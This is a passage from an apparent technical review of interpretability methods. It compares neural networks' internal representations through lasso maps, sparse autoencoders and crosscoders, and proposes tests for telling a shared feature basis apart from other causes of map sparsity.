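A single outlier coordinate can produce high kurtosis even if all the other axes are arbitrary. For example, if 1,279 entries are normally distributed with unit variance and one has a value of 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A lasso map between two such streams might match the outlier coordinates and be dense everywhere else. This is another reason not to conclude much from the near-zero R² of the lasso maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted between residual streams.

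Yamins and Nayebi reach a similar conclusion from theory. They find that in transformers the axes of hidden neurons match, attention heads correspond more loosely, and the residual stream agrees only up to a linear map. They think this explains why Kapoor and colleagues found no privileged axes in vision transformers. If they are right, hidden neurons are a much better place than the residual stream to look for sparse maps.

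Models with a common origin are an exception. Brown and colleagues gave networks the same frozen first few blocks and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing just two blocks substantially raised the permutation correlation of the whole network, both in a vision transformer and in a convolutional network with a residual stream. The early blocks seem to determine the axes that later blocks use. A sparse map between two fine-tuned versions of the same base model may therefore reflect inherited axes, so it is poor evidence that networks converge on the same axes independently.

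### Finding axes from the activations

Where the units are arbitrary, a researcher can try to find better axes from the activations. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* that if separate training runs end with the same outputs, their intermediate layers are nearly the same up to a rotation, reflection and shift. The possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where L measures how much the later layers distort small distances. A distortion of 1% gives a factor of 0.14, and 10% gives 0.46, so the guarantee is strong only if the later layers barely stretch or compress the representation.

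Nelson and colleagues remove the remaining rotation with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for axes along which the activations are as statistically independent as possible. If ICA succeeds in both networks, the two sets of components should match one-to-one, up to order and sign. In their experiments on pretrained models, ICA resolved much of the ambiguity.

ICA finds the same components however we rotate the original activations, so Ng lists it among the preprocessing steps that make a learner rotationally invariant. Unlike a sparse map between units, a sparse lasso map between ICA components is therefore evidence that the networks share directions whether or not any unit lies along them. However, standard ICA finds at most as many directions as there are units, so it can't separate all the features in superposition.

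## Superposition, learned dictionaries and artefacts of the penalty

When a network represents more features than it has units, no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Two such networks can represent the same features and still need a dense map between their units, because each mixes the features differently. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might undo the mixing first, so that the map connects features instead of units. Whether this helps depends on how well the SAE recovers the features and whether a second SAE would find the same ones.

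### The same features in different mixtures

Longon and colleagues write a network's activations as Y = ZA. Each row of Z lists the strengths of all the features on one input, and the mixing matrix A specifies how much each feature contributes to each unit. Since A already stands for the source activations here, we can write the two networks as

A = ZW_A and B = ZW_B,

with the same features Z but different mixing matrices.

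Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. If a unit in one network represents a single feature, and a unit in the other adds that feature to two more with equal weights, the two units have a correlation of 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. With n features in the mixture, the correlation is 1/√n. One-to-one matching would rate these two units as a mediocre match, but a lasso map would predict the mixed unit well, because a weighted sum of three single-feature units reproduces it exactly.

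The difficulty for the lasso starts when both networks mix their features. In the following example, each network stores three features in two units.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Source unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Target unit 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Let each input activate one feature, at a positive or negative strength, and let the features have equal variance. The best linear map gives both source units a weight of 1/3 for target unit 1, and weights of 1/3 and −2/3 for target unit 2. All four weights are non-zero, yet R² is only 1/3. For large networks that mix their features at random, the expected R² is the number of source units divided by the number of features, or 0.125 with 512 units and 4,096 features. A low R² from a dense map is therefore weak evidence that two networks represent different features.

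If we could use the features themselves as the source, the map would be W_B. In the example, it predicts the target exactly, with two non-zero weights per column. The number of non-zero weights for each target unit would then equal the number of features that unit mixes.

Recovering the features from the source units requires a nonlinear step. Source activations of (2, 2) could come from feature 3 at strength 2, or from features 1 and 2, each at strength 2. If only one feature is active, it must be feature 3. This solution also has the smaller L1 norm, 2 rather than 4, so an L1 penalty on the features would favour it. A linear readout can't use the fact that only one feature is active, and the best one recovers each feature with an R² of only 2/3.

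### When units align with features and when sparse recovery works

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) worked out conditions under which a classifier's units each represent a single feature, and conditions under which they mix features that a sparse method can still separate. They assume that a set of underlying variables generates each input, and that the class probabilities depend on r independent linear combinations of those variables.

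Their first result concerns the layer that feeds the final linear readout. If this layer has at least r units and the classifier is perfectly trained, the layer's activations are a linear function of the variables, apart from any part that the readout ignores. With fewer than r units, the best activations are generally nonlinear.

Two perfectly trained classifiers with enough units are therefore linearly related in the part their readouts use, even if there are more variables than units. The task determines which r combinations matter, so both classifiers keep the same ones. The two networks in the table keep different combinations, so they couldn't both be optimal for the same task with two units. How much superposition lowers the R² of a dense map thus depends on whether training leads the networks to keep the same information.

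Zhou and Klindt's theorem that units align with single variables requires as many units as variables, and every variable must be relevant to the task. The variables and activations must be non-negative, and each variable must follow an exponential distribution within each class. The classes must be equally common and have equal entropy. Among equally accurate solutions with the same within-class variance, training must choose the one with the smallest mean squared activation.

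The last condition rules out units that mix variables. For example, if two independent variables each have mean 1 and variance 1, a unit that copies one of them has a mean squared activation of 1 + 1² = 2. A unit that adds both and divides by √2 has the same variance, but its mean is √2, so its mean squared activation is 3. Mixing variables in a non-negative unit always raises the mean squared activation in this way. Two networks that met all the conditions would be related by a map with one positive weight in each column, the same pattern that Yamins and Nayebi derive from the kinks of the ReLU.

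In simulations with five variables and five units, Zhou and Klindt found that alignment could be slow. Without weight decay, which pushes a network's weights towards zero during training, three of ten runs reached an average matched correlation of 0.9 within a million updates. With the strongest weight decay they tried, all ten did. Alignment then remained high (0.97) when they replaced the ReLU output with a linear one, but fell to 0.05 when the variables had random signs. Non-negative variables therefore seem to matter much more for alignment than non-negative activations, but we don't know whether the features of real networks behave like these variables.

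Sparse recovery instead requires that at most k variables are active on any input and that no two such inputs give the same r combinations. A perfectly trained classifier with at least r units then preserves enough information to identify every variable. Longon and colleagues give a similar result for pairs of networks. If both mixing matrices nearly preserve the length of every sparse combination of features, exact sparse recovery returns the same features from both networks, up to order and sign.

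Zhou and Klindt tested recovery of 16 variables from eight units, with one, two or three variables active at a time. The lasso recovered the variables almost perfectly. Least squares reached an R² of only about 0.5, which is the ratio of units to variables.

This lasso takes one activation vector at a time and uses a known matrix D of feature directions to estimate a sparse code of feature strengths. The comparison is good evidence that sparse inference can separate mixed features. It doesn't test whether a map between two networks should be sparse, because the lasso estimates a code rather than a map.

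An SAE has a harder task because it also has to learn D. When Zhou and Klindt used dictionary learning, which learns the directions from the activations alone, recovery was imperfect even on data that satisfied the assumptions. The average matched correlation was about 0.86 with one active variable and fell considerably with two or three.

They also looked for signs of shared variables in real networks. Units that scored as more interpretable tended to have a closer counterpart in another network. This held for all 12 ordered pairs of four vision models and, more weakly, for language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Lasso columns for interpretable units may therefore be sparser than average, at least in vision models.

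### Replacing units with SAE latents

Longon and colleagues tested whether SAEs reveal agreement that superposition hides. In their toy networks, each of the 64 features was active on 10% of inputs. They trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network, then computed the soft matching score between the latents of paired networks. For pairs of networks with 16 or 32 units, the latents scored much higher than the original units, and with 32 units the score approached 1. It fell for the pair with eight units, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common.

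The test was repeated on pairs of ImageNet classifiers trained from different random starts. For a vision transformer, latents matched better than units at both layers tested, with a larger gain at the deeper one. For ResNet-50, latents matched better at the deeper layer and worse at the middle one. Features in middle layers may be less superposed, in which case an SAE has little to separate but still adds errors.

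Linear regression gave more mixed results. Ridge regression generally predicted the other network's raw units better from SAE latents than from raw units. Regression from latents to latents predicted worse than regression from units to units in every case except the toy networks with 32 units.

The success of the latents-to-units map fits the theory, because only the source has to be separated into features. The map can then mix those features as the target does. Replacing a network's units with its SAE latents also improved the prediction of fMRI responses, by 13.9% for ResNet-50 and 3.5% for the transformer. But nobody can check the latents of a real network against its true features, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might improve prediction by constructing new features.

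They suggest that the latents-to-latents map does worse because it combines the errors of two SAEs. Thresholding probably contributes too. A latent is exactly zero on most inputs, and if the two SAEs divide up a feature slightly differently, a weighted sum of source latents will seldom be zero on the same inputs as the target latent. SAE errors presumably affect soft matching as well, but raw units score so low there that even imperfect latents can do better.

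These experiments show that latents can be better predictors, but because they used ridge regression, they don't show that each target unit needs only a few latents. A lasso from latents to raw units would test that, and the theory predicts that each column would have as many non-zero weights as the target unit has features.

Rare latents make this test difficult. Even after standardising, a latent active on 0.1% of inputs needs a weight about 16 times as large as that of a latent active on half of them to stay in the map (see the formula for on-off units in the section on the L1 penalty). It also provides only about 1,000 active examples per million inputs. The lasso could therefore drop many rare features that the target unit uses, making the list too short.

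### Dense maps that carry features between language models

A dense map between units can still preserve individual features. Chen and colleagues showed this with affine maps between the residual streams of smaller and larger models from the same family. The table gives next-token losses, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss when activations are mapped from the smaller model to the larger one and back before the smaller model continues its forward pass.

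| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The round trips lose almost nothing, so the larger model's activation space can hold nearly all the information in the smaller one's. The one-way maps do worse. For Pythia and Gemma, feeding the smaller model's activations into the larger model gives a higher loss than using the smaller model alone. The claim that stitched models perform close to the originals fits GPT-2 much better than the other two.

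Chen and colleagues used the maps to transfer an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one. They mapped the larger model's activations down, applied the smaller model's SAE, and mapped the reconstruction back up. Since the maps are affine, these steps are equivalent to a new SAE for the larger model. This SAE was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its directions span only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. But using it as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed to explain around 90% of the variance in Pythia's activations by 30–50%.

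They also transferred probes, classifiers that predict a property from the activations, and steering vectors, which researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour. Across eight datasets, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model and applied to the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering vectors that made Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

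Features tied to sentence structure transferred more consistently than features tied to meaning, which tended to transfer either well or badly. An average such as R² would hide this difference.

The loss function had no L1 term, so the experiments don't test whether a sparse map would have worked as well. They do show that a researcher can transfer a feature from one model to another without finding matching units. Since the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary, we should expect a dense map here.

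Transferring an SAE from the smaller model to the larger one also produces latents that correspond roughly one-to-one, because each latent in the larger model is a copy of one in the smaller model. The map between latents is therefore sparse by construction. Finding the same correspondence between SAEs trained separately on the two models would be much stronger evidence of shared features.

### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

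SAEs trained separately on the same model often find different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the latents one-to-one and counted a matched pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

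By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so an SAE can miss features that a person would recognise as meaningful.

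Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the SAE's training objective, which isn't convex and has many local minima. Fitting a lasso map is a convex problem, but the map can still vary if its input dimensions change from run to run. A lasso map between the latents of two networks might find a single clear counterpart for 30% of target latents. If the figure for two SAEs trained on the same network is only 42%, most of the failures to match come from the SAEs rather than from differences between the networks.

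SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents on each input. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents increased. Earlier studies found that more than 90% of latents were shared in GPT-2, but they used smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty.

No number of latents is obviously correct. Paulo and Belrose review earlier evidence that a latent in a small SAE can split into several more specific ones in a larger SAE, and that a second SAE can break latents down further. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, and that we shouldn't treat its latents as the complete list of features the model uses.

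Dictionary size affects the sparsity of a map. Suppose that a small SAE has one latent for punctuation, and a larger SAE has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each active at strength 1 on a different 1% of tokens. The map from the larger SAE to the smaller one predicts the punctuation latent exactly with three weights. The map in the opposite direction predicts each specific latent with one weight and an R² of about 0.33. Both SAEs could come from the same network, so the number of weights and the drop in accuracy are not evidence of a difference between networks.

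Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account of the instability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable latents carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

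Gerasimov and colleagues also showed in a synthetic model that latents can be unstable even when SAEs recover the underlying structure. If a feature occupies several dimensions, SAEs with different seeds can recover the same low-dimensional subspace but use different directions within it. A lasso map between two such SAEs would be dense within the group of latents for that feature and sparse elsewhere. This fits the second of the four claims in the first section, that small groups span matching subspaces but single coordinates don't correspond. Restricting a map to stable latents would make its columns easier to interpret but would leave out features of this kind.

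### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one shared dictionary for several models instead of matching separate dictionaries afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 500, is meant to represent the same feature in all four.

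During training, the method aligns the texts across the models' tokenisers, scales the four sets of latent activity so that no model dominates, and adds them up. It then keeps the same 128 most active latents for every model. On half of the training steps, it selects the latents using the activity of one randomly chosen model, so that each encoder also learns to work alone. The loss includes the error of reconstructing each model's activations from every other model's latents.

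The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Its corresponding latents were 1.8 times as correlated across models as latents from separate SAEs matched after training. When each model's 128 latents were selected independently, an average of 59 were the same in all four models.

The training objective rewards this agreement, so most of it is weak evidence that the models would have similar latents without joint training. For the same reason, a lasso map between the models' shared latents would probably be close to the identity.

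Adding a new model is a better test, because the latents were learned without it. Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, froze it, and trained only an encoder and decoder for the missing model. On average, the added model's reconstructions explained 97.9% as much variance as those of an SAE trained on that model alone. The models therefore have enough in common for a single set of latents to describe all of them well, although other sets might do so equally well.

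Reconstructing one model's activations from another's latents explained 74.9% of the variance on average and did better than the best affine map between raw activations for all 12 ordered pairs, as we would expect if superposition limits linear maps. However, the comparison is biased towards the dictionary, because the method used all four models, including the target, to choose the active latents and rescaled them using the size of the target's own activity. A fairer comparison would use only information from the source.

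Models may also use shared latents differently. A score for each latent's effect on the model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between pairs of models. Ognev and colleagues describe the functional alignment as partial.

### Crosscoders and latents that look specific to one model

A crosscoder is an earlier kind of shared dictionary that researchers use to find what changes when they fine-tune a model. It reads the activations of the original (base) model and the fine-tuned (chat) model together and computes one activity f_j for each latent j. Each latent has two decoder vectors, d_j^base and d_j^chat, which reconstruct the two models' activations. The standard loss adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

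μ Σ_j f_j (||d_j^base|| + ||d_j^chat||).

If the base decoder vector has a length near zero, the latent appears to be specific to the chat model. Researchers measure this with

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (||d_j^chat|| − ||d_j^base||) / max(||d_j^chat||, ||d_j^base||)],

which is 0.5 for a latent that is equally strong in both models and 1 for one with no base vector. Latents with Δ of at least 0.9 count as chat-only.

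*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared latent look chat-only.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is either absent or present at a constant strength, and contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the base model's. If no other latent overlaps with it, and the loss uses half the squared error with μ = 0.4, the best solution soft-thresholds the two lengths separately, to 0.6 and 0. Δ is then 1, although the true lengths give 0.8. An ordinary SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations would instead penalise the length of the combined vector. It would shrink both parts by the same factor, to about 0.63 and 0.25, so Δ would stay at 0.8. The lasso and the group lasso differ in the same way.

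The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder replaces one shared latent with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both new latents are active whenever the shared one would have been, the reconstruction is the same. The penalty is also the same, because it already adds the two lengths separately. Minimising the loss therefore does not favour the shared latent.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues fitted each chat-only latent to the base model's activations without a penalty. They multiplied the latent's chat vector by its activity, found the scale β at which the result best matched those activations, and divided β by the corresponding scale for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the table, a latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6. The last two rows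 compare models before and after more specialised training.

| Model | Latents specific to the fine-tuned model (L1) | False | Latents specific to the fine-tuned model (BatchTopK) | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
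| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

The BatchTopK crosscoder drops the L1 penalty. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks latent activations by their value times the summed lengths of the latent's decoder vectors, and keeps the top nk. Removing the penalty prevents complete shrinkage, because nothing then pushes a weak base vector towards zero. The limit on active latents also discourages decoupling, because a split feature takes up two of the nk places and a shared latent takes up only one.

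Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 had ratios below 0.2 with BatchTopK, compared with 13 with the L1 penalty. Within the BatchTopK group, latents with higher Δ were also more important to the chat model's behaviour. Adding the half with the higher Δ to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other.

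BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes priority over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The zeros in the last two rows therefore don't prove that the specialised training added no new features. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the active latents separately for each model, but this increased decoupling and didn't reveal more latents that were truly specific to the chat model.

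### What carries over to lasso maps

The crosscoder's penalty applies to latent activity multiplied by the lengths of the decoder vectors, not to the weights of a map from one network to another. The error rates in the table therefore don't measure how often a lasso map wrongly excludes a source unit.

The mechanism behind complete shrinkage also applies to lasso maps, because soft-thresholding removes weak contributions in both cases. The remedy of measuring the contribution again without the penalty applies too. A researcher can refit the selected source units by least squares, then check how much adding an excluded unit improves held-out R². Decoupling also has a close parallel, since the lasso objective is the same however weight is divided between identical source units.

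Both problems can go unnoticed when a model predicts well. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders captured the difference in behaviour between Gemma's base and chat models almost equally well. Adding all of either crosscoder's latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses. Only the labels attached to the latents were unreliable. A lasso map can likewise predict well while its support is a misleading guide to which source units matter.

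Reproducibility also does not rule out artefacts of the penalty. L1-penalised SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do, but the crosscoder results suggest that the L1 penalty can produce the same error with every seed.

For maps between SAE latents, the effects of the two penalties can combine. If an SAE minimises ||h − Dz||² + λ||z||₁ and a feature's direction is perpendicular to the others, the best code sets the feature's latent to zero whenever its strength is below λ/2. A feature that is slightly weaker in the source network than in the target might therefore have a latent only in the target SAE. The lasso map would show no counterpart for it, and refitting wouldn't help, because the feature would be missing from the source dimensions. If the raw source units predict the target latent much better than the source latents do on held-out inputs, the source SAE has discarded information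 that the network contains.

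## Tests that separate a shared basis from other causes of sparsity

A map can be sparse because units match, but also because the penalty is strong, the activity is low-dimensional, or one network began as a copy of the other. We can find out which tests distinguish these causes by running the tests on artificial pairs of networks whose relationship we choose.

### Four synthetic pairs

In each pair, both networks have a layer of 512 uncorrelated units with unit variance.

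- **Permuted pair:** every source unit represents one feature, and the target has the same units in a different order.
- **Rotated pair:** the source is the same, but a random rotation mixes its units to give the target.
- **Fine-tuned pair:** every source unit adds up eight unrelated features of equal strength. The target is a fine-tuned copy, in which 4% of each unit's variance is new and unrelated to the source.
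- **Unrelated pair:** the two networks represent statistically independent features.

The table assumes plentiful data and a least-squares refit of the selected source dimensions.

| Pair | R² of the dense map | Source dimensions for an R² of 0.5 | The same after rotating the source | Strongest true claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted | 1 | 1 | about 64 | shared feature basis |
| Rotated | 1 | about 64 | about 64 | linear predictability |
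| Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 1 | about 68 | single units correspond |
| Unrelated | 0 | never reached | never reached | none |

The permuted and fine-tuned pairs give nearly identical results, although the best single feature explains only an eighth of a unit's variance in the fine-tuned pair. Nothing in the map distinguishes the two pairs, so a researcher has to find out separately what the units represent.

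In the rotated pair the networks share every feature, yet the map is dense. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes what looks like a real case in nine copies of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different random starts. An SAE trained on one copy's residual stream reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After a single fitted rotation of those activations, its explained variance came within 0.025 of that of an SAE used on its own network. McCann also reports that 98% of SAE decoder directions matched across copies with a cosine above 0.5. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would typically leave best matches of about 0.2, so this result is hard to reconcile with one, and the reconstruction test is the better evidence.

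The unrelated pair fits poorly at any λ. With 5,000 inputs, the dense map would explain about 10% of the variance in the training data by chance, and its R² on held-out data would be about −0.11. A low R² is harder to interpret for real networks, because superposition can also cause it.

### Step 1: plot accuracy against the number of source dimensions

One test is to fit the lasso at many values of λ, refit each support by least squares, and plot held-out R² against the number of source dimensions per target unit, with the R² of a converged dense map on the same plot.

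This step rules out sparsity that comes only from the penalty. In the rotated pair, a penalty strong enough to leave only five source dimensions produces a sparse map, but its R² is about 0.08, compared with 1 for the dense map. The dense map's R² also identifies the unrelated pair.

A sparse map can come close to the dense fit and still miss an important feature. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that has to report an easy feature and a hard one in the same way. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%, so a map that missed the hard feature completely would lose only about 0.05 of R².

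### Step 2: rotate the source axes and repeat

The rotation control described earlier computes the same curve after several random rotations of the source. If the map needs far fewer dimensions on the original axes than on the rotated ones, low-dimensional activity can't explain the sparsity. This test separates the permuted pair from the rotated pair.

Studies of single neurons use a similar baseline. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted its highest correlation with any axis of a randomly rotated layer. The average difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model. In GPT-2 small, it exceeded 0.5 for 5.7% of neurons at the last checkpoint studied, but a cut-off of 0.4 raises that share to 11.3% and a cut-off of 0.6 lowers it to 2.4%. Since no cut-off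 is obviously right, it is better to report the whole distribution of differences.

### Step 3: shuffle the inputs and try untrained networks

Shuffling the rows of B pairs each input's source activations with another input's target activations, so any fit that remains is due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows how much apparent agreement chance can produce. If two independent layers have d_A and d_B uncorrelated units with unit variance, the squared sample covariances between them over n inputs have an expected sum of d_A·d_B/(n − 1). For two 512-unit layers and 1,000 inputs, this is about 262, although the true value is zero.

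Each of these covariances is small, but the lasso picks out the largest. Among 512 unrelated source units, the strongest chance correlation with a given target unit is typically about 0.10, so with any λ below that, even a shuffled target unit gets nonzero weights on some source units.

Held-out data prevent most of this from inflating R², but they don't correct for trying many layers and reporting the best. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and the best of 144 independent chance scores is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The shuffled runs must therefore repeat the entire search, including the choice of λ. A real score higher than the best scores from all 99 such runs has a p-value of 0.01. For convolutional layers, the shuffle should move whole images.

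Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to several measures, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar pairs of inputs are in each network. Larger vision and language models had appeared to converge on CKA and other measures of overall structure, but most of that trend disappeared after the correction. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in the other.

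Comparison with untrained networks of the same architecture tests whether training produced the match. The result can depend on the measure, so the untrained baseline for a lasso map should also come from lasso maps. In the unit-to-unit matching by Brown and colleagues, untrained networks mostly scored higher than trained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a different method. It described each of 162 vision models by 50 non-negative dimensions, derived from the similarities between the model's representations of 22,248 object images, and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in other models. Untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the minimum. These dimensions don't change when a network's axes rotate, so they are evidence of shared features but not of shared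 axes.

### Step 4: fit maps in both directions

A map from A to B can be accurate just because A contains more information than B. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, trained stitching layers in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 vision networks. For many pairs, stitching worked much better in one direction than in the other. They recommend using the lower of the two scores as the measure of similarity.

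For a sparse map, the links themselves should also be reciprocal:

1. Standardise both sets of units and fit a lasso in each direction.
2. Keep the link between source unit i and target unit j only if both maps give it a non-zero weight.
3. Put units that are connected by these links into the same group.
4. Within each group, refit both maps without a penalty, and check that both have a high held-out R².

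Small groups that pass are good candidates for matching subspaces, and groups with one unit on each side are candidates for single-unit matches. In the first section's chain of overlapping sums, the forward map is sparse, but the reciprocal links join the whole layer into one group. Near-duplicate units can wrongly split a group, because the lasso may drop one of them in one direction and break a genuine link. Clustering highly correlated units before step 1 makes this less likely.

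### Step 5: use new seeds and new inputs

If independently trained networks give an equally sparse map, inherited axes can't be the reason, as they are in the fine-tuned pair.

Stability selection checks whether the support depends on the particular sample, but all its subsamples come from the same distribution. Suppose a source unit responds to grass, a target unit responds to cows, and their activations have a correlation of 0.9 across a set of farm photographs. The map gives the grass unit a weight of 0.9 and has an R² of 0.81, however often we resample the photographs. On images where cows and grass are unrelated, the same map has an R² of −0.81. We should therefore test the map on a new distribution without refitting it.

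Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis with cluttered scenes instead of images centred on one object. Models ranked similarly by how universal their dimensions were, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.83 when they left out whole families of models.

### Step 6: remove the selected source units

Setting source units to zero inside a fitted lasso map is not a useful test. The unselected units have weights of zero, so removing them can't change the prediction.

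One informative test is to delete the selected units from A and refit the map. If R² barely falls, other units carry the same information, and the selected set is only one of several that would predict about as well. Deleting the same number of unselected units gives a baseline for the fall in R².

Another version tests whether the source network uses the units by removing them and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. To test whether matched units have similar roles, a researcher can remove each unit from its own network and compare the inputs on which each network performs worse.

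Removing too many units does so much general damage that the choice of units matters less. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of a language model's units most associated with grammatical agreement had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, compared with 0.97% for random units. When 5% of units were removed, the effects were 15.17% and 12.72%.

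Selected units can also fail the test. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for units involved in mathematics and in reasoning about other people's beliefs. Across 11 language models and five vision-language models, removing the 1% of units that responded most to the relevant task lowered performance no more than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units lowered performance the most.

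The control group should be the same size as the selected group. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* compared removing the neurons shared across models, about 5% of the total, with removing all the others, and found that removing the others had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this means the models would work almost as well without the other 95%, which is surprising enough to need checking with equal-sized groups.

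Removing units by setting them to zero can also mislead, because it can push activations outside their normal range. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that the resulting damage may have nothing to do with what the units represent. Replacing each unit's activation with its average is gentler, and the control units should have similar variance to the units being tested.

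Redundancy causes the opposite error. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the model's predictions by a negligible amount, less than 0.001 nats. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

### Matching the steps to the four claims

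| Claim | Results that support it | Synthetic pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The target is linearly predictable | The dense map beats shuffled inputs on held-out data (steps 1 and 3) | permuted, rotated, fine-tuned |
| Small groups span matching subspaces | Few source dimensions are enough, rotation increases the number, and small reciprocal groups predict each other (steps 1, 2 and 4) | permuted, fine-tuned |
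| Single units correspond | The reciprocal groups have one unit on each side (step 4) | permuted, fine-tuned |
| The networks share a feature basis | Each matched unit also represents a single feature | permuted |

Comparing against untrained networks and networks trained from new seeds shows how a match arose, and removing the matched dimensions shows whether the networks use them. These tests aren't needed for the four claims, but they matter for the larger question of whether networks converge on the same solution.

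The last claim needs evidence from outside the six steps. With computer-generated images, a researcher can measure how much of each unit's variance the best single property explains. With natural images, the nearest equivalent is to fit a lasso from SAE latents to each unit and count the latents with nonzero weights, but that count depends on the SAE. A shared feature basis is the hardest of the four claims to establish because no complete list of a real network's features exists.

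### Stitches that work between unlike networks

A stitched network, which runs the target's later layers on the mapped activations, can perform well even when the two representations have little in common, so good performance does not establish a shared basis.

Task-loss matching often failed to pick out the right layer in the layer-identification test by Balogh and Jelasity, described earlier. The right layer is the layer itself within one network, and the layer in the same position between networks. The table compares task-loss matching with other measures for ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10.

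| Measure | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Different ResNets | Different transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Task-loss training started from the direct-matching solution. For a layer stitched to itself, that solution was already a perfect map, so training made the match worse. All four measures did poorly between different transformers, where guessing among 12 layers would be right 8.3% of the time. The test therefore clearly favours direct matching only for ResNets.

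Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built two networks known to use different information. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale images and another to recognise plain patches of colour. They used task-loss matching to connect the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later ones. Although the input contained no digits, the stitched network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task.

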